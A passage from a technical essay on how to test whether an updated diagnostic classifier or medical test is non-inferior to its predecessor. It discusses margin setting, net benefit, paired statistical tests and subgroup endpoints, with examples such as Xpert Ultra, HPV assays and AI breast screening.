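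Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg accept that the weight is subjective and recommend calculating net benefit over a range of reasonable risk thresholds. This often shows which option is better, but not always. In their invented example, a new blood marker spares 25 of 75 men an unnecessary biopsy and misses 3 of 25 serious cancers. At a risk threshold of 10%, using the marker has a lower net benefit than performing a biopsy on every man, but at 20% it has a higher one. Vickers and colleagues consider both thresholds reasonable.

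Prevalence causes a similar difficulty because it varies between clinics and over time. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* compares hypothetical cancer tests at a fixed risk threshold of 10%. A test with 99% sensitivity has a higher net benefit than a more specific test with 90% sensitivity when 20% of patients have cancer (0.151 against 0.144), but a lower one when 12.5% do (0.072 against 0.074). Many test sets also contain a much higher proportion of sick people than a clinic would see. About half of the scans in the ContaCT study showed an occlusion, so net benefit calculated at that prevalence would greatly overstate the value of extra sensitivity in ordinary use.

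If the rule demands a minimum gain in net benefit, it must also state the unit of that gain. *Decision curve analysis revisited* points out that the size of a difference in net benefit depends on which outcome counts as the positive one, although its sign does not. The loss in the worked example is 0.0003 when counted in true positives and 0.015 when counted in true negatives.

Separate limits avoid these disputes, but they are arbitrary. Van Calster and colleagues object to demands such as "at least 90% sensitivity" because the right level depends on specificity and prevalence, and they see no basis for such minimums in decision theory. The same objection applies to a 5-point margin that nobody has derived from the harms. However, gains in sensitivity benefit people with the condition, while losses in specificity harm people without it, and a limit caps how much one group can lose for the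 other's benefit. It also restricts the damage if the weight or the assumed prevalence is wrong.

A sensible rule can require the candidate to stay within a limit on each endpoint and the lower confidence bound for its change in net benefit to be above zero. Net benefit cannot rise unless at least one endpoint improves, so the rule doesn't need to require an improvement separately. The limits can also be looser than margins used alone, because the net-benefit test weighs gains against losses more finely.

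In the test on 1,000 people with the condition and 1,000 without, the threshold shift would meet 5-point limits. On net benefit, it would fail at 1% prevalence, where the interval for the change would be about −0.0005 to −0.0001, and pass at 10%, where the interval would be about +0.0014 to +0.0035. *Composite endpoints for malaria case-management* describes a graph by Newcombe that plots a weighted difference between two strategies against prevalence, with a confidence interval. The new strategy is superior wherever the whole interval lies above zero. A maker could use this graph by fixing the weight and the range of prevalences before the test and requiring superiority across that range.

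### Xpert Ultra: a revised tuberculosis test

Xpert MTB/RIF is a laboratory test rather than a machine-learning model. It detects tuberculosis DNA in sputum and checks for resistance to rifampicin, a major tuberculosis drug. Its maker, Cepheid, revised it because it missed too many cases. The new version, Xpert Ultra, can detect much smaller amounts of bacteria.

Dorman, Schumacher and colleagues (2018), in *Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra for detection of Mycobacterium tuberculosis and rifampicin resistance*, compared the two versions in eight countries. They ran both on the same sputum specimen from each patient and used four cultures from later specimens to decide who had tuberculosis. Of the 1,439 adults in the main comparison, 462 had it. Ultra has a new result called "trace" for the smallest detectable amounts of the bacterium. In an analysis added after the study, the researchers counted trace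 results as negative.

| Version | Cases found, of 462 | False positives, of 977 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xpert | 383 | 17 | 83% | 98% |
| Ultra | 408 | 43 | 88% | 96% |
| Ultra, trace counted as negative | 395 | 24 | 86% | 98% |

With Ultra, sensitivity rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 3.3 to 8.0) and specificity fell by 2.7 (1.7 to 3.9). The gain in sensitivity was 17 points among patients whose bacteria were too few to see under a microscope, and 13 among patients with HIV. Specificity fell most, from 98% to 93%, among people who had had tuberculosis before. Dorman and colleagues suspect that Ultra was often detecting real tuberculosis DNA, some of it from dead bacteria.

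The last row of the table comes close to a comparison at matched specificity. Without trace results, Ultra found 12 more cases than Xpert and gave 7 more false positives, which suggests that the test itself had improved. Counting trace results as positive works like lowering the threshold, adding 13 cases and 19 false positives. A later study in three Chinese hospitals, *The Practical Value of Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra for Diagnosis of Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, gives less evidence that the test itself improved. Ultra was more sensitive than Xpert only when trace results counted as positive. When they counted as negative, its sensitivity was slightly lower (88.3% against 89.4%), as was its specificity (97.7% against 98.3%).

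Dorman and colleagues had set a non-inferiority margin of 7 points for sensitivity in patients with few bacteria, and margins of 3 points for detecting rifampicin resistance. They set none for specificity in detecting tuberculosis, the endpoint that got worse. Ultra would have met a 5-point margin on that endpoint, but not a 3-point one, because the interval extended to a loss of 3.9 points.

In *Estimated clinical impact of the Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra cartridge*, Kendall, Schumacher and colleagues (2017) instead estimated what the trade-off would mean for patients by simulating a switch to Ultra in three settings. They estimated 7 extra unnecessary treatments for each death averted in a South African HIV clinic, 38 in an Indian tuberculosis centre and 372 in Chinese primary care. They assumed 12% prevalence in both of the first two settings, but in the HIV clinic Ultra increased sensitivity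 more and missed cases were more likely to be fatal. The estimates are very uncertain. When the researchers used specificity figures only from countries with less tuberculosis, the Chinese ratio fell to 14, with a range that included no extra unnecessary treatments.

In January 2017, a group of experts had assessed Ultra for the World Health Organization (WHO, 2017), using an earlier analysis of the same study and similar modelling. The group estimated that Ultra would lead to between 10 and 500 unnecessary treatments per death prevented, and noted that the acceptable number would probably vary between settings. It nevertheless declared Ultra non-inferior for detecting both tuberculosis and rifampicin resistance, and WHO stated that Ultra could replace Xpert in all settings. The published analysis was less favourable on resistance, because the interval for the change in sensitivity extended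 to a loss of 3.2 points, just beyond the 3-point margin.

The experts addressed part of the trade-off by interpreting trace results according to the patient and the type of sample. For people with HIV, for children and for samples from outside the lungs, a trace result was enough to start treatment. Other adults were to have a second test on fresh sputum. Kendall and colleagues found that how trace results were interpreted made little difference to the number of unnecessary treatments per death averted. Ignoring trace results more than halved the extra unnecessary treatments but reduced the deaths averted by a similar proportion.

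## Setting the non-inferiority margin for each endpoint

Xpert Ultra's loss of specificity would pass with a 5-point margin but fail with a 3-point one. Since the margin can decide the result, a manufacturer needs to justify its choice. Drug regulators have a method for this, but it relies on a comparison with placebo, and a classifier has no obvious equivalent of a placebo.

### M1 and M2 in drug trials

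Researchers usually run a non-inferiority drug trial because giving some patients a placebo would be unethical. They compare the new drug only with one already in use. A new drug that does slightly worse might be far better than nothing or useless, depending on how well the old drug works.

FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) uses two quantities. M1 is the full benefit over placebo that researchers assume the old drug has in the new trial. M2 is the largest loss of that benefit that doctors would accept. M2 is a clinical judgement, but it cannot exceed M1, because a new drug that loses all of M1 may have no effect.

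FDA's evaluation of reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack, shows how to calculate the margin. Reteplase was compared with an older drug, streptokinase, which had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points in pooled placebo-controlled trials, with a lower 95% confidence bound of 2.1. To be cautious, FDA used the lower bound as M1. It then decided that a new drug should keep at least half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and FDA approved the drug.

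There is no formula for M2. FDA says that cardiovascular trials usually set it at half of M1. Antibiotic trials commonly use margins of 10 to 15 percentage points because the benefits are much larger. A wider margin may be reasonable if treatment failure is reversible or if the new drug has another advantage, such as fewer side effects. Drug companies had complained that the draft guidance defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", and the final version gave no new definition, according to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*.

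The same considerations apply to classifiers such as ContaCT, where they support a smaller margin on sensitivity than on specificity because a missed stroke can cause permanent harm. A wide margin is easier to justify for a candidate that can work from a cheaper scan than for one that its maker has only retrained.

### What takes the place of placebo

The simplest substitute for placebo is chance, meaning an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.5. Testers know which patients in the test set have the condition, so they can measure directly how far the incumbent's AUC is above 0.5. They don't have to assume that the incumbent still works as well as it did in past trials, as drug researchers do with an old drug.

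Chance is a very low standard, though. ContaCT's AUC of 0.91 is 0.41 above chance, so a rule that required a replacement to keep half of this benefit would accept an AUC of 0.705. A program that flags people at random can have any sensitivity, depending on how many it flags, so a fair comparison of sensitivity requires it to have the same specificity as the incumbent. If the incumbent has 88% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the random program flags 10% of people and finds 10% of the cases. M1 is then 78 points, and a margin of half that, 39 points, would allow sensitivity to fall from 88% to 49%, which no stroke service would accept.

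Another option is to compare the classifier with unaided clinicians. Feng and colleagues equate placebo with standard care without machine-learning software, which is what patients would otherwise receive. But the software may not be more accurate than the clinicians. Fehr and colleagues set the thresholds of tuberculosis programs to match a radiologist's sensitivity, which would make M1 for sensitivity roughly zero and allow no loss of sensitivity. Such a program can still be very useful in a clinic without a radiologist. ContaCT's main benefit is speed. If the endpoint were the share of occlusions reported within ten minutes, that share would probably be close to zero with unaided care, and M1 would be large.

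The previous standard of care can also stand in for placebo. *Is a Single Nephrographic Phase Computed Tomography Sufficient for Detecting Urothelial Carcinoma* (Galtung, Lauritzen and colleagues, 2023) compared a four-scan CT examination with a single scan from the same examination in 308 patients with visible blood in their urine. Earlier studies had found CT about 15 percentage points more accurate than the older X-ray examination, so the study used 15 points as the benefit and half of that, 7.5 points, as the margin. FDA's method would start from the lower confidence bound for the 15 points, which would give a smaller margin. Accuracy was 85.0% with four scans and 83.1% with one. The confidence interval for the loss extended to 6.7 points, which is less than the margin, so the single scan was non-inferior.

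A margin on accuracy does little to limit the loss of sensitivity, however. Only 45 of the 308 patients had cancer. A 7.5-point loss of accuracy means about 23 more misclassified patients, and all of them could be missed cancers, about half of the total. Observed sensitivity fell only from 93.3% to 91.1%, but the published interval extended to a loss of 16.3 points. That interval seems to have been calculated as if the two readings came from different patients. A rough paired calculation, based on two cancers found only with four scans and one found only with the single scan, gives a limit nearer 10 points. This is still more than 7.5, so sensitivity needed its own margin.

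### Keeping a share of the incumbent's performance

Chance can be a useful baseline if the candidate has to keep much more than half of the benefit. Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026), in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, required 90%. They converted five models that predict death within a year of a heart transplant into nomograms, which are charts that let a doctor add up points for each risk factor. Each nomogram had to keep more than 90% of its source model's AUC above chance:

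AUC(new) − 0.5 > 0.90 × (AUC(old) − 0.5)

The right-hand side equals 0.90 × AUC(old) − 0.45. Moving everything to the left gives the test quantity:

*T* = AUC(new) − 0.90 × AUC(old) − 0.05

A nomogram passed if the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for *T* was above zero. The source models had AUCs between 0.619 and 0.646, so the rule allowed AUC losses of only about 0.012 to 0.015.

All five nomograms passed in a test on 9,255 transplants performed after those in the training data. *T* ranged from +0.012 to +0.023, and the smallest lower bound was +0.006. Pigot and colleagues also made five shorter nomograms with 5 to 11 terms, none of which passed. After they re-estimated the effect of each risk factor, two of the five passed. One of the failures had a lower bound of −0.0003.

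Pairing made it possible to test such small margins. A nomogram and its source model ranked the same patients similarly, so the intervals for *T* were much narrower than those for each AUC, in some cases extending only 0.005 either side of the estimate. The AUC intervals extended about 0.02 either side, more than the whole margin.

Passing this test doesn't make a nomogram good enough for clinical use. Pigot and colleagues note that their criterion measures how closely a nomogram matches its source model, rather than whether it is clinically adequate, and a nomogram with an AUC of 0.62 does not do much better than guessing.

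For a classifier with a fixed threshold, a maker could apply the same idea to sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for any program that flags people at random. The incumbent, with 88% sensitivity and 90% specificity, scores 0.78. Keeping 90% of this score allows a combined loss of 7.8 percentage points but doesn't determine how to divide that loss between the two endpoints.

### Counting the patients affected

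A margin in percentage points is easier to judge when converted to numbers of patients. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people and 1% have the condition. A margin of 5 percentage points on sensitivity allows 5 more missed cases among the 100 people who have it. The same margin on specificity allows 495 more false alarms among the other 9,900. At 10% prevalence, the margins allow 50 additional missed cases and 450 additional false alarms.

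A programme can also calculate the margins from the number of extra follow-up examinations and missed cases it would accept. At 1% prevalence, 100 of every 10,000 people screened have the disease and 9,900 do not. Suppose the programme has the staff for 100 more follow-up examinations per 10,000 people screened, and its doctors would accept at most two more missed cases. The margins are then 100/9,900, or about 0.01, for specificity and 2/100, or 0.02, for sensitivity. Doctors, managers and patients can discuss these counts without knowing any statistics.

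The prevalence should come from the clinics that will use the software, not from the test set. If prevalence varies between clinics, a fixed limit on extra missed cases per 10,000 people tested gives the smallest sensitivity margin where the condition is most common, and a fixed limit on extra false alarms gives the smallest specificity margin where it is rarest. At 10% prevalence, a limit of two extra missed cases per 10,000 people would mean a sensitivity margin of 0.002. A programme where prevalence varies this much might do better to limit extra missed cases per 100 people with the condition.

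### Making the two margins equally harmful

Counting patients doesn't show whether 5 missed cases are worse than 495 false alarms. The weight used in net benefit does. At a risk threshold of 2%, one missed case is as harmful as 49 false alarms, so 5 missed cases are as harmful as 245 false alarms. Spread over 9,900 people without the condition, 245 false alarms amount to a loss of specificity of about 0.025. A sensitivity margin of 0.05 therefore matches a specificity margin of about 0.025. In general, for prevalence *p* and risk threshold *t*,

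specificity margin = sensitivity margin × [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*t* / (1 − *t*)]

The matching specificity margin depends heavily on both the risk threshold and the prevalence. If the threshold is 5%, the margin falls to about 0.01. If the threshold stays at 2% but the prevalence is 10%, it rises to 0.27, and few clinics would have the staff to handle that many extra false positives. At that prevalence, it makes more sense to set the specificity margin first. A specificity margin of 0.05 then matches a sensitivity margin of about 0.009, so the usual 5 percentage points would be very generous for sensitivity.

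Equal harm fixes the ratio between the margins but not their size. To set the size, a maker can measure M1 in net benefit. At the same 1% prevalence and 2% risk threshold, the incumbent, with 88% sensitivity and 90% specificity, finds 88 cases per 10,000 people and raises 990 false alarms. Those false alarms do as much harm as missing about 20 cases, so the net benefit is about 68 cases. Without the software, the best policy would be to follow up nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, so M1 is about 68 cases.

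If the candidate has to keep 90% of this benefit, the total loss can be worth at most 6.8 cases. Dividing that loss equally between the endpoints gives margins of about 0.034 for sensitivity and 0.017 for specificity. Margins of 0.05 on both would allow a loss worth about 15 cases, or 22% of the benefit, if sensitivity and specificity both fell by the full margin.

These margins are only as reliable as the assumed prevalence and risk threshold. But they show decision-makers what share of the software's benefit they might be giving up, which a conventional 5-point margin does not.

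### Absolute and relative margins

All the sensitivity and specificity margins so far are absolute margins, which limit a difference in percentage points, whereas a relative margin limits a ratio. FDA moved from absolute to relative margins for clot-dissolving drugs because death rates after heart attacks were falling as care improved. A drug that prevents a quarter of deaths saves 20 lives per 100 patients when 80 would otherwise die, but only 5 when 20 would. An absolute margin based on the older trials could therefore exceed the old drug's present benefit.

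Researchers use relative margins for tests that detect human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes cervical cancer. *Criteria for second generation comparator tests* (Arbyn, Cuschieri and colleagues, 2024) describes these margins, which apply to detecting precancer of at least moderate grade. Relative sensitivity is the new test's sensitivity divided by the comparator's, and relative specificity is the same ratio for specificity. The lower 90% confidence bound must be at least 0.90 for relative sensitivity and 0.98 for relative specificity. The original comparators were two older tests, chosen because randomised trials had shown that screening with them prevented more cancers than examining cells under a microscope.

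In a Dutch study, *Comparing the Cervista HPV HR Test and Hybrid Capture 2 Assay*, one of these comparators, Hybrid Capture 2, detected 60 of 65 women with precancer and had a specificity of 96%. With those figures, the criteria would allow sensitivity to fall by about 9 percentage points but specificity by only 2. Cervista, the competing test, detected 59 of the 65 women, but its specificity was 90%. Its relative sensitivity was 0.98 and its relative specificity was about 0.94, well below the specificity limit.

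The specificity limit is tight because precancer is rare among the women screened. Davies, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Urine human papillomavirus testing for cervical screening*, found precancer in 1.6% of participants in north-west England. At that prevalence, a 9-point loss of sensitivity would mean about 15 more missed cases per 10,000 women, and a 2-point loss of specificity would mean about 190 more false positives. These losses would be equally harmful if one missed precancer were as bad as about 13 false positives.

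To estimate a ratio of sensitivities, researchers need to examine only people who test positive on at least one of the tests, because the number of people with the condition cancels out (59/65 divided by 60/65 is 59/60). Davies and colleagues compared urine samples with ordinary cervical samples, but followed up only women whose cervical sample was positive. They therefore had to count as a false positive any precancer that only the urine test detected, so their results may understate the urine test's accuracy.

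Arbyn and colleagues set stricter criteria for a test that will itself become a comparator, since losses can accumulate when each new test is judged against the last. If two tests in a row each kept 90% of the previous test's sensitivity, only 81% of the original would remain. A new comparator needs at least three validation studies and a relative sensitivity of at least 0.95. The confidence interval for the pooled results must also include 1 or lie entirely above it. This excludes a test that is within the margin but almost certainly worse than the comparator, which ordinary non-inferiority rules would accept. However, more data make this requirement harder to meet, because a large enough study will detect even a trivial loss.

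A single study of the usual size can rarely show non-inferiority at the 0.95 limit. *Clinical validation of the HPVIR high-risk HPV test on cervical samples* included 67 women with precancer and 799 without, and the two tests disagreed on seven of the 67. Even if their sensitivities had been equal, that much disagreement would have extended the confidence interval to a loss of about 6.5 percentage points, which meets the 0.90 limit but not the 0.95 limit.

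### When the incumbent is close to 100%

An existing classifier with 99% sensitivity misses one case in 100. With a margin of 0.05, its replacement could miss six and still count as non-inferior. The table shows how the same margin affects other existing classifiers, and what two alternatives would allow.

| Incumbent's sensitivity | Missed cases per 100, before and after a 5-point loss | Increase in missed cases | Loss allowed by a relative sensitivity of 0.95, in points | Loss allowed if missed cases may rise by a quarter, in points |
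|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 and 25 | 1.25 times | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 88% | 12 and 17 | 1.4 times | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 5 and 10 | 2 times | 4.75 | 1.25 |
| 99% | 1 and 6 | 6 times | 4.95 | 0.25 |

Limiting the percentage increase in missed cases makes the allowed loss in sensitivity shrink as the incumbent classifier's sensitivity approaches 100%. A relative margin on sensitivity has the opposite effect, allowing slightly larger losses for better incumbents.

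A very sensitive incumbent can call for a smaller margin, because doctors often use such a test to rule out a disease, and a small loss of sensitivity can make it useless for this. Suppose that 10% of patients have the disease, specificity is 90%, and a doctor will send a patient home only if the risk is below 0.5%. At 99% sensitivity, a patient with a negative result has a 0.12% risk of disease and can go home. At 94%, the risk is 0.74%, so the doctor would follow up everyone regardless of the result. The extra missed cases alone don't clearly justify a smaller margin, since five more per 100 patients with the disease do the same harm to those five whether the incumbent missed one or 20.

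In this example the 5-point margin is larger than M1. Without the software, the doctor would follow up all 10,000 patients. The incumbent spares 8,100 healthy people a follow-up, which at a 0.5% risk threshold is worth detecting about 41 cases. It misses 10 cases, so its net benefit is about 31 cases. If its sensitivity were 5 points lower, it would miss 50 more cases.

Feng and colleagues use the same margins for every model in their formal definition, but suggest that in practice a margin could depend on the incumbent. As the incumbent improves, the methods above change the margin in opposite directions. Keeping 90% of the incumbent's AUC above chance allows a loss of 0.012 from an AUC of 0.62 but 0.041 from ContaCT's 0.91, because ContaCT's AUC is further above chance. A limit on missed cases gives the better model a smaller margin. A maker could calculate both margins for the same endpoint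 and use the smaller one.

Whichever formula the maker chooses, the plan should state it before the test and allow for uncertainty about the incumbent's performance. If the maker inserts the incumbent's measured sensitivity into the formula as a fixed value, chance variation in the test sample will change the margin. Pigot and colleagues avoided this problem by including both AUCs in *T* and calculating one interval for *T*.

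Very small margins require large studies. Even if the two versions agreed on every person with the condition, a study would need nearly 1,500 such people to show that sensitivity has fallen by less than 0.25 percentage points. With a 5-point margin, it would need 72.

### Margins chosen to make a study affordable

Researchers sometimes choose a margin partly because a smaller one would make the study too large. FDA acknowledges that large cardiovascular trials seldom require a new drug to keep more than half of the old one's benefit, even where doctors might reasonably want more, because requiring more would usually make the trial infeasible. Galtung and colleagues say that a smaller margin would have made their study harder to complete. They calculated that they needed 200 to 229 patients, and halving the margin would have roughly quadrupled that.

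Cost is a weaker reason to accept a wide margin for a classifier update than for a new drug. In drug research, a strict margin may make a trial so expensive that nobody tests a useful treatment. If a classifier update fails, the clinic can keep using the current version, and paired testing on stored scans is often cheap. The main exception is rare conditions, where cases are scarce. The maker could then collect cases from more hospitals, or admit that the available data determined the margin and report the smallest margin that the results would have met.

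Published studies give quite different reasons for their margins:

| Source | Endpoint | Margin | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigot and colleagues | AUC | Keep more than 90% of the AUC above chance | Modelled on FDA's M2 |
| Galtung and colleagues | Accuracy | 7.5 points | Half of the gain over the older examination; less radiation and lower use of resources |
| Arbyn and colleagues | Relative sensitivity and specificity | 0.90 and 0.98 | International guidelines from 2009 |
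| Davies and colleagues | Relative specificity | 0.95 | Threshold suggested by an earlier study, HPValidate |

Four examples are too few to show how common each approach is, but they do show that a borrowed margin can determine whether a test passes. In the study by Davies and colleagues, specificity was 85.2% with urine and 87.8% with cervical samples, a ratio of 0.97. Urine testing passed with the 0.95 margin but would have failed the 0.98 criterion for ordinary HPV tests. The wider margin may be justified because urine tests could reach women who avoid cervical examinations. To show this, researchers would have to estimate how many more women would take part and weigh the cancers prevented against the extra false positives.

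## Testing that no endpoint has become unacceptably worse

With a margin for each endpoint, the maker can run a non-inferiority test on each and accept the candidate only if it passes them all. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Its null hypothesis is that at least one endpoint has fallen by its margin or more. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* (Stark, Hesse and colleagues, 2022) treats it as the standard way to combine sensitivity and specificity when a study compares two diagnostic tests.

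### Why each test can use the full error rate

Researchers who run several tests often divide the error rate among them, because each extra test is another chance of a false success. An intersection-union test doesn't need this correction, and the proof is short. Suppose the candidate's specificity has truly fallen by the margin or more. The candidate can pass only if it passes every test, including the one on specificity, and the chance of passing that one is at most 2.5%. So:

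P(passes every test) ≤ P(passes the specificity test) ≤ 2.5%

The same argument applies if any other endpoint has fallen too far. It holds for any number of endpoints, even if their results are correlated.

The true error rate is often much lower. If sensitivity and specificity have both fallen by exactly their margins, the chance of passing both tests is 0.025 × 0.025, or one in 1,600, because the two tests use different patients. Some statisticians have therefore suggested relaxing each test, for example from a 5% level to 6% or 7%. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a guidance document for drug makers, calls this unacceptable because every one of these endpoints is critical. The proof also shows that relaxing the tests can raise the error rate of the whole procedure to the relaxed rate, which happens when one endpoint is at its margin and the others are almost certain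 to pass.

The intersection-union test supports only the joint claim that no endpoint has fallen by its margin. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it doesn't guarantee that all the confidence bounds are correct at once. Each bound can be wrong in 2.5% of studies, so with ten independent endpoints, at least one bound could be wrong in about 22% of studies. A maker who wants to claim that all ten bounds hold together needs wider intervals, for instance ones with an error rate of 0.25% each.

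A maker whose candidate fails on specificity also cannot simply present the sensitivity result as a success, since that would give the study two chances to succeed. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual two human readers with one human reader and Google's AI, using past mammograms from 45,602 women in London. In both arms, pairs of specialists settled the cases that needed arbitration. With AI, sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points higher (95% interval −0.7 to 3.2) and specificity was 0.3 points higher (0.0 to 0.6), so both easily met the 5-point margins. The researchers corrected for testing two endpoints, perhaps for this reason, but claiming non-inferiority on both did not require it. The correction would have mattered only if they had wanted to claim non-inferiority on one endpoint after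 failing on the other.

### A worked example

Suppose a maker tests both versions of a classifier on 400 people with the condition and 1,000 without it. The numbers are invented.

| Endpoint | People | Only the candidate is right | Only the incumbent is right | Change | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 400 | 34 | 14 | +0.050 | 0.0171 | +0.016 |
| Specificity | 1,000 | 30 | 45 | −0.015 | 0.0086 | −0.032 |

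The standard errors come from the earlier formula for paired tests, and each lower bound is the change minus 1.96 standard errors. For sensitivity, the change is 20/400, or 0.050, and the standard error is √(48 − 20²/400)/400, or 0.0171. The lower bound is above zero, so sensitivity passes with any margin. For specificity, the lower bound is −0.032, so it passes with a margin of 0.05 but fails with a margin of 0.03, regardless of the gain in sensitivity. The estimated loss in specificity is 1.5 percentage points, but the study has too few healthy people to rule out a loss of 3.

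Whether the candidate passes depends on the error rate as well as the margin. At a one-sided error rate of 5%, which the criteria for HPV tests use, the bound would be −0.029 and the candidate would pass with the 0.03 margin. The maker therefore has to fix the error rate and the margin before seeing the results.

### When the simple formula is unreliable

This standard-error formula works well when there are many discordant pairs, but it can be badly wrong when there are few. If two versions agree on all of 20 patients, it gives a standard error of zero and a lower bound of zero, so the candidate would pass with any margin, however small, even though 20 patients are too few to support that conclusion.

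Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, gives a better method, called a score test. It calculates the standard error as if the true loss were exactly the margin, ε, so it allows for disagreements that the sample happened not to contain. With *b* for the patients whom only the candidate classifies correctly, *c* for those whom only the incumbent does and *n* for everyone in the group, the test statistic is

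*z* = (*b* − *c* + *n*ε) / √(*n*(2*q* − ε(1 + ε)))

and the endpoint passes if *z* is above 1.96. Here *q* is the estimated share of patients whom only the incumbent would classify correctly if the loss were exactly ε. It is the larger solution of

2*nq*² − (*b* + *c* + (2*n* − *b* + *c*)ε)*q* + *c*ε(1 + ε) = 0

The matching confidence bound is the value of −ε at which *z* equals 1.96. For perfect agreement on 20 patients, it is −0.16, so the candidate would fail a test with a 5-point margin. For the larger samples in the worked example, the score method moves each bound by less than 0.001.

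Tango compared the methods in simulations with a true loss of 10 points, a margin of 10 points and a nominal error rate of 5%. The simple formula did worst when the candidate corrected none of the incumbent's mistakes. It then wrongly passed the candidate about 19% of the time with 30 patients and about 9% with 80. The score test's error rate stayed between 3.6% and 5.3% in all simulated conditions.

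The simple formula fails with 30 patients because it passes a candidate when the sample contains no gains and at most one loss. If the candidate truly loses 10% of patients and gains none, there is about an 18% chance of such a sample. The formula would also pass these results at a nominal rate of 2.5%, so a stricter rate would not help. Losses without gains arise whenever a maker only raises the decision threshold, since the candidate then catches no new cases.

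Stark and colleagues recommend Tango's interval for paired diagnostic studies, partly because the simple interval can extend to impossible values. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes the same interval and its companion test as the standard approach for paired non-inferiority studies. Software can calculate Tango's interval instantly, so there is little reason to use the simple formula except as a rough check.

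The score test still relies on a bell-curve approximation, which may be poor in very small samples. For this case, Hsueh, Liu and Chen (2001), in *Unconditional exact tests for equivalence or non-inferiority for paired binary endpoints*, propose an exact test, which adds up the probabilities of all possible results at least as favourable to the candidate as the one observed. These probabilities depend on the unknown rate at which the two versions disagree, so an unconditional exact test allows for the least favourable rate.

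With a margin of zero, Tango's statistic becomes (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*), the statistic of McNemar's test, which is the usual test of whether two paired proportions differ. In the simulations of *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the common exact version of the test, which considers only the discordant pairs, was too cautious, with an error rate barely above 3% even with 100 pairs. The mid-*p* test, a slightly less cautious variant, stayed much closer to the intended rate. Neither version tests non-inferiority, because McNemar's null hypothesis contains no margin.

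All these methods assume that each patient's result is independent of the others. Several scans from one patient would break this assumption, and so would a group of scans read by the same people. Warren and colleagues therefore used a standard error that accounted for similar decisions by the same pair of readers.

They also assume a result from both versions for every patient, but a classifier may be unable to process some scans. The AI in the breast-screening study excluded 8.7% of women, including those with implants or with more or fewer than four images. Hengelbrock and colleagues developed a method that also uses patients with only one of the two results, but it assumes that a missing result is no more likely to be wrong than an observed one. This would be risky for software that rejects blurred scans. It is safer to include each rejected scan in the comparison and score it by what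 the clinic would do with it, such as sending it to a human reader.

### "No detected harm" is a much weaker rule

A maker might instead accept a candidate unless the data show that it is unacceptably worse. The candidate then fails only if the upper confidence bound for the difference in performance lies below −ε. This rule makes an unacceptably worse candidate more likely to pass in a small study, as does treating a non-significant difference as equivalence.

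Zhang and colleagues compare the two rules for a model whose score has truly fallen by 20 points, with a margin of 5 points, a standard error of 10 points and a 5% error rate. The model's probability of release is 0.558 under the "no detected harm" rule and 0.00083 under the non-inferiority test. Under the "no detected harm" rule, this probability rises to about 0.81 with a quarter of the data, which doubles the standard error, and falls to about 0.09 with four times the data.

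Correcting for many endpoints makes the "no detected harm" rule even weaker. Zhang and colleagues simulated a model that had lost 2.2 points on one slice of the data and gained 8 points on every other slice. The margin was 2 points, and each slice had 512 examples. The model passed the rule in 92.7% of 20,000 trials with one slice and in 99.7% with 32 slices. The rate rose because the correction required much stronger evidence of harm on each slice to block release. The model passed the non-inferiority test in 2.9% of trials with one slice and 2.6% with 32, within the test's 5% error rate.

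A loss of 2.2 points is only slightly worse than a loss of 2, so the 99.7% figure overstates the practical danger. The calculation with a 20-point loss is more worrying.

### Subgroups as further endpoints

The maker can protect groups such as the emergency patients without laboratory tests by treating sensitivity and specificity in each important subgroup as further endpoints with their own margins. The proof still applies, so each test can use the full 2.5% significance level, even if the subgroups overlap.

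Requiring every endpoint to pass reduces power. FDA gives the example of two independent endpoints, each with an 80% chance of passing when the treatment works. The chance of passing both is 64%. With ten independent endpoints, even a 90% chance on each gives only a 35% chance of passing them all. The loss of power is smaller when the endpoints are positively correlated, because their failures tend to occur together.

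Zhang and colleagues measured this effect with a safe model that had gained 1 point on every slice. Each slice again had 512 examples and a 2-point margin. The model passed in 96% of trials with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. Dividing the error rate by the number of slices, which the joint claim does not require, lowered these rates to 16% with eight slices and almost zero with 32. With 2,048 examples per slice, the model passed the uncorrected test almost every time, whatever the number of slices.

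Small subgroups are therefore the main difficulty. Suppose 80 of the 400 people with the condition in the worked example belong to one ethnic group, and the versions disagree on ten of them, five in each direction. The observed change is zero, but the lower bound is about −0.08, so the candidate fails if the margin is 5 points. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to update small models that recognise handwritten digits. They had only 35 to 37 test images per digit and a 3-point margin, and all ten attempts failed. They also chose a very cautious bound, about 41 points below the estimate, so even a perfect model could not have passed. A score test would not have solved the problem either, because even a candidate that agreed with the incumbent on every image would have needed 88 images per digit to pass.

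The breast-screening study shows how hard this is when subgroups are small. Warren and colleagues examined 29 subgroups by characteristics such as age, ethnicity and X-ray machine, and 25 of them contained fewer than 300 women with cancer. Among the 35 women with cancer whose images came from Siemens machines, AI detected two fewer cancers. Sensitivity was therefore 5.7 points lower with AI, with a confidence interval from −14.3 to 0. If the results with and without AI differed only on those two cancers, Tango's method would extend the interval to a loss of about 19 points.

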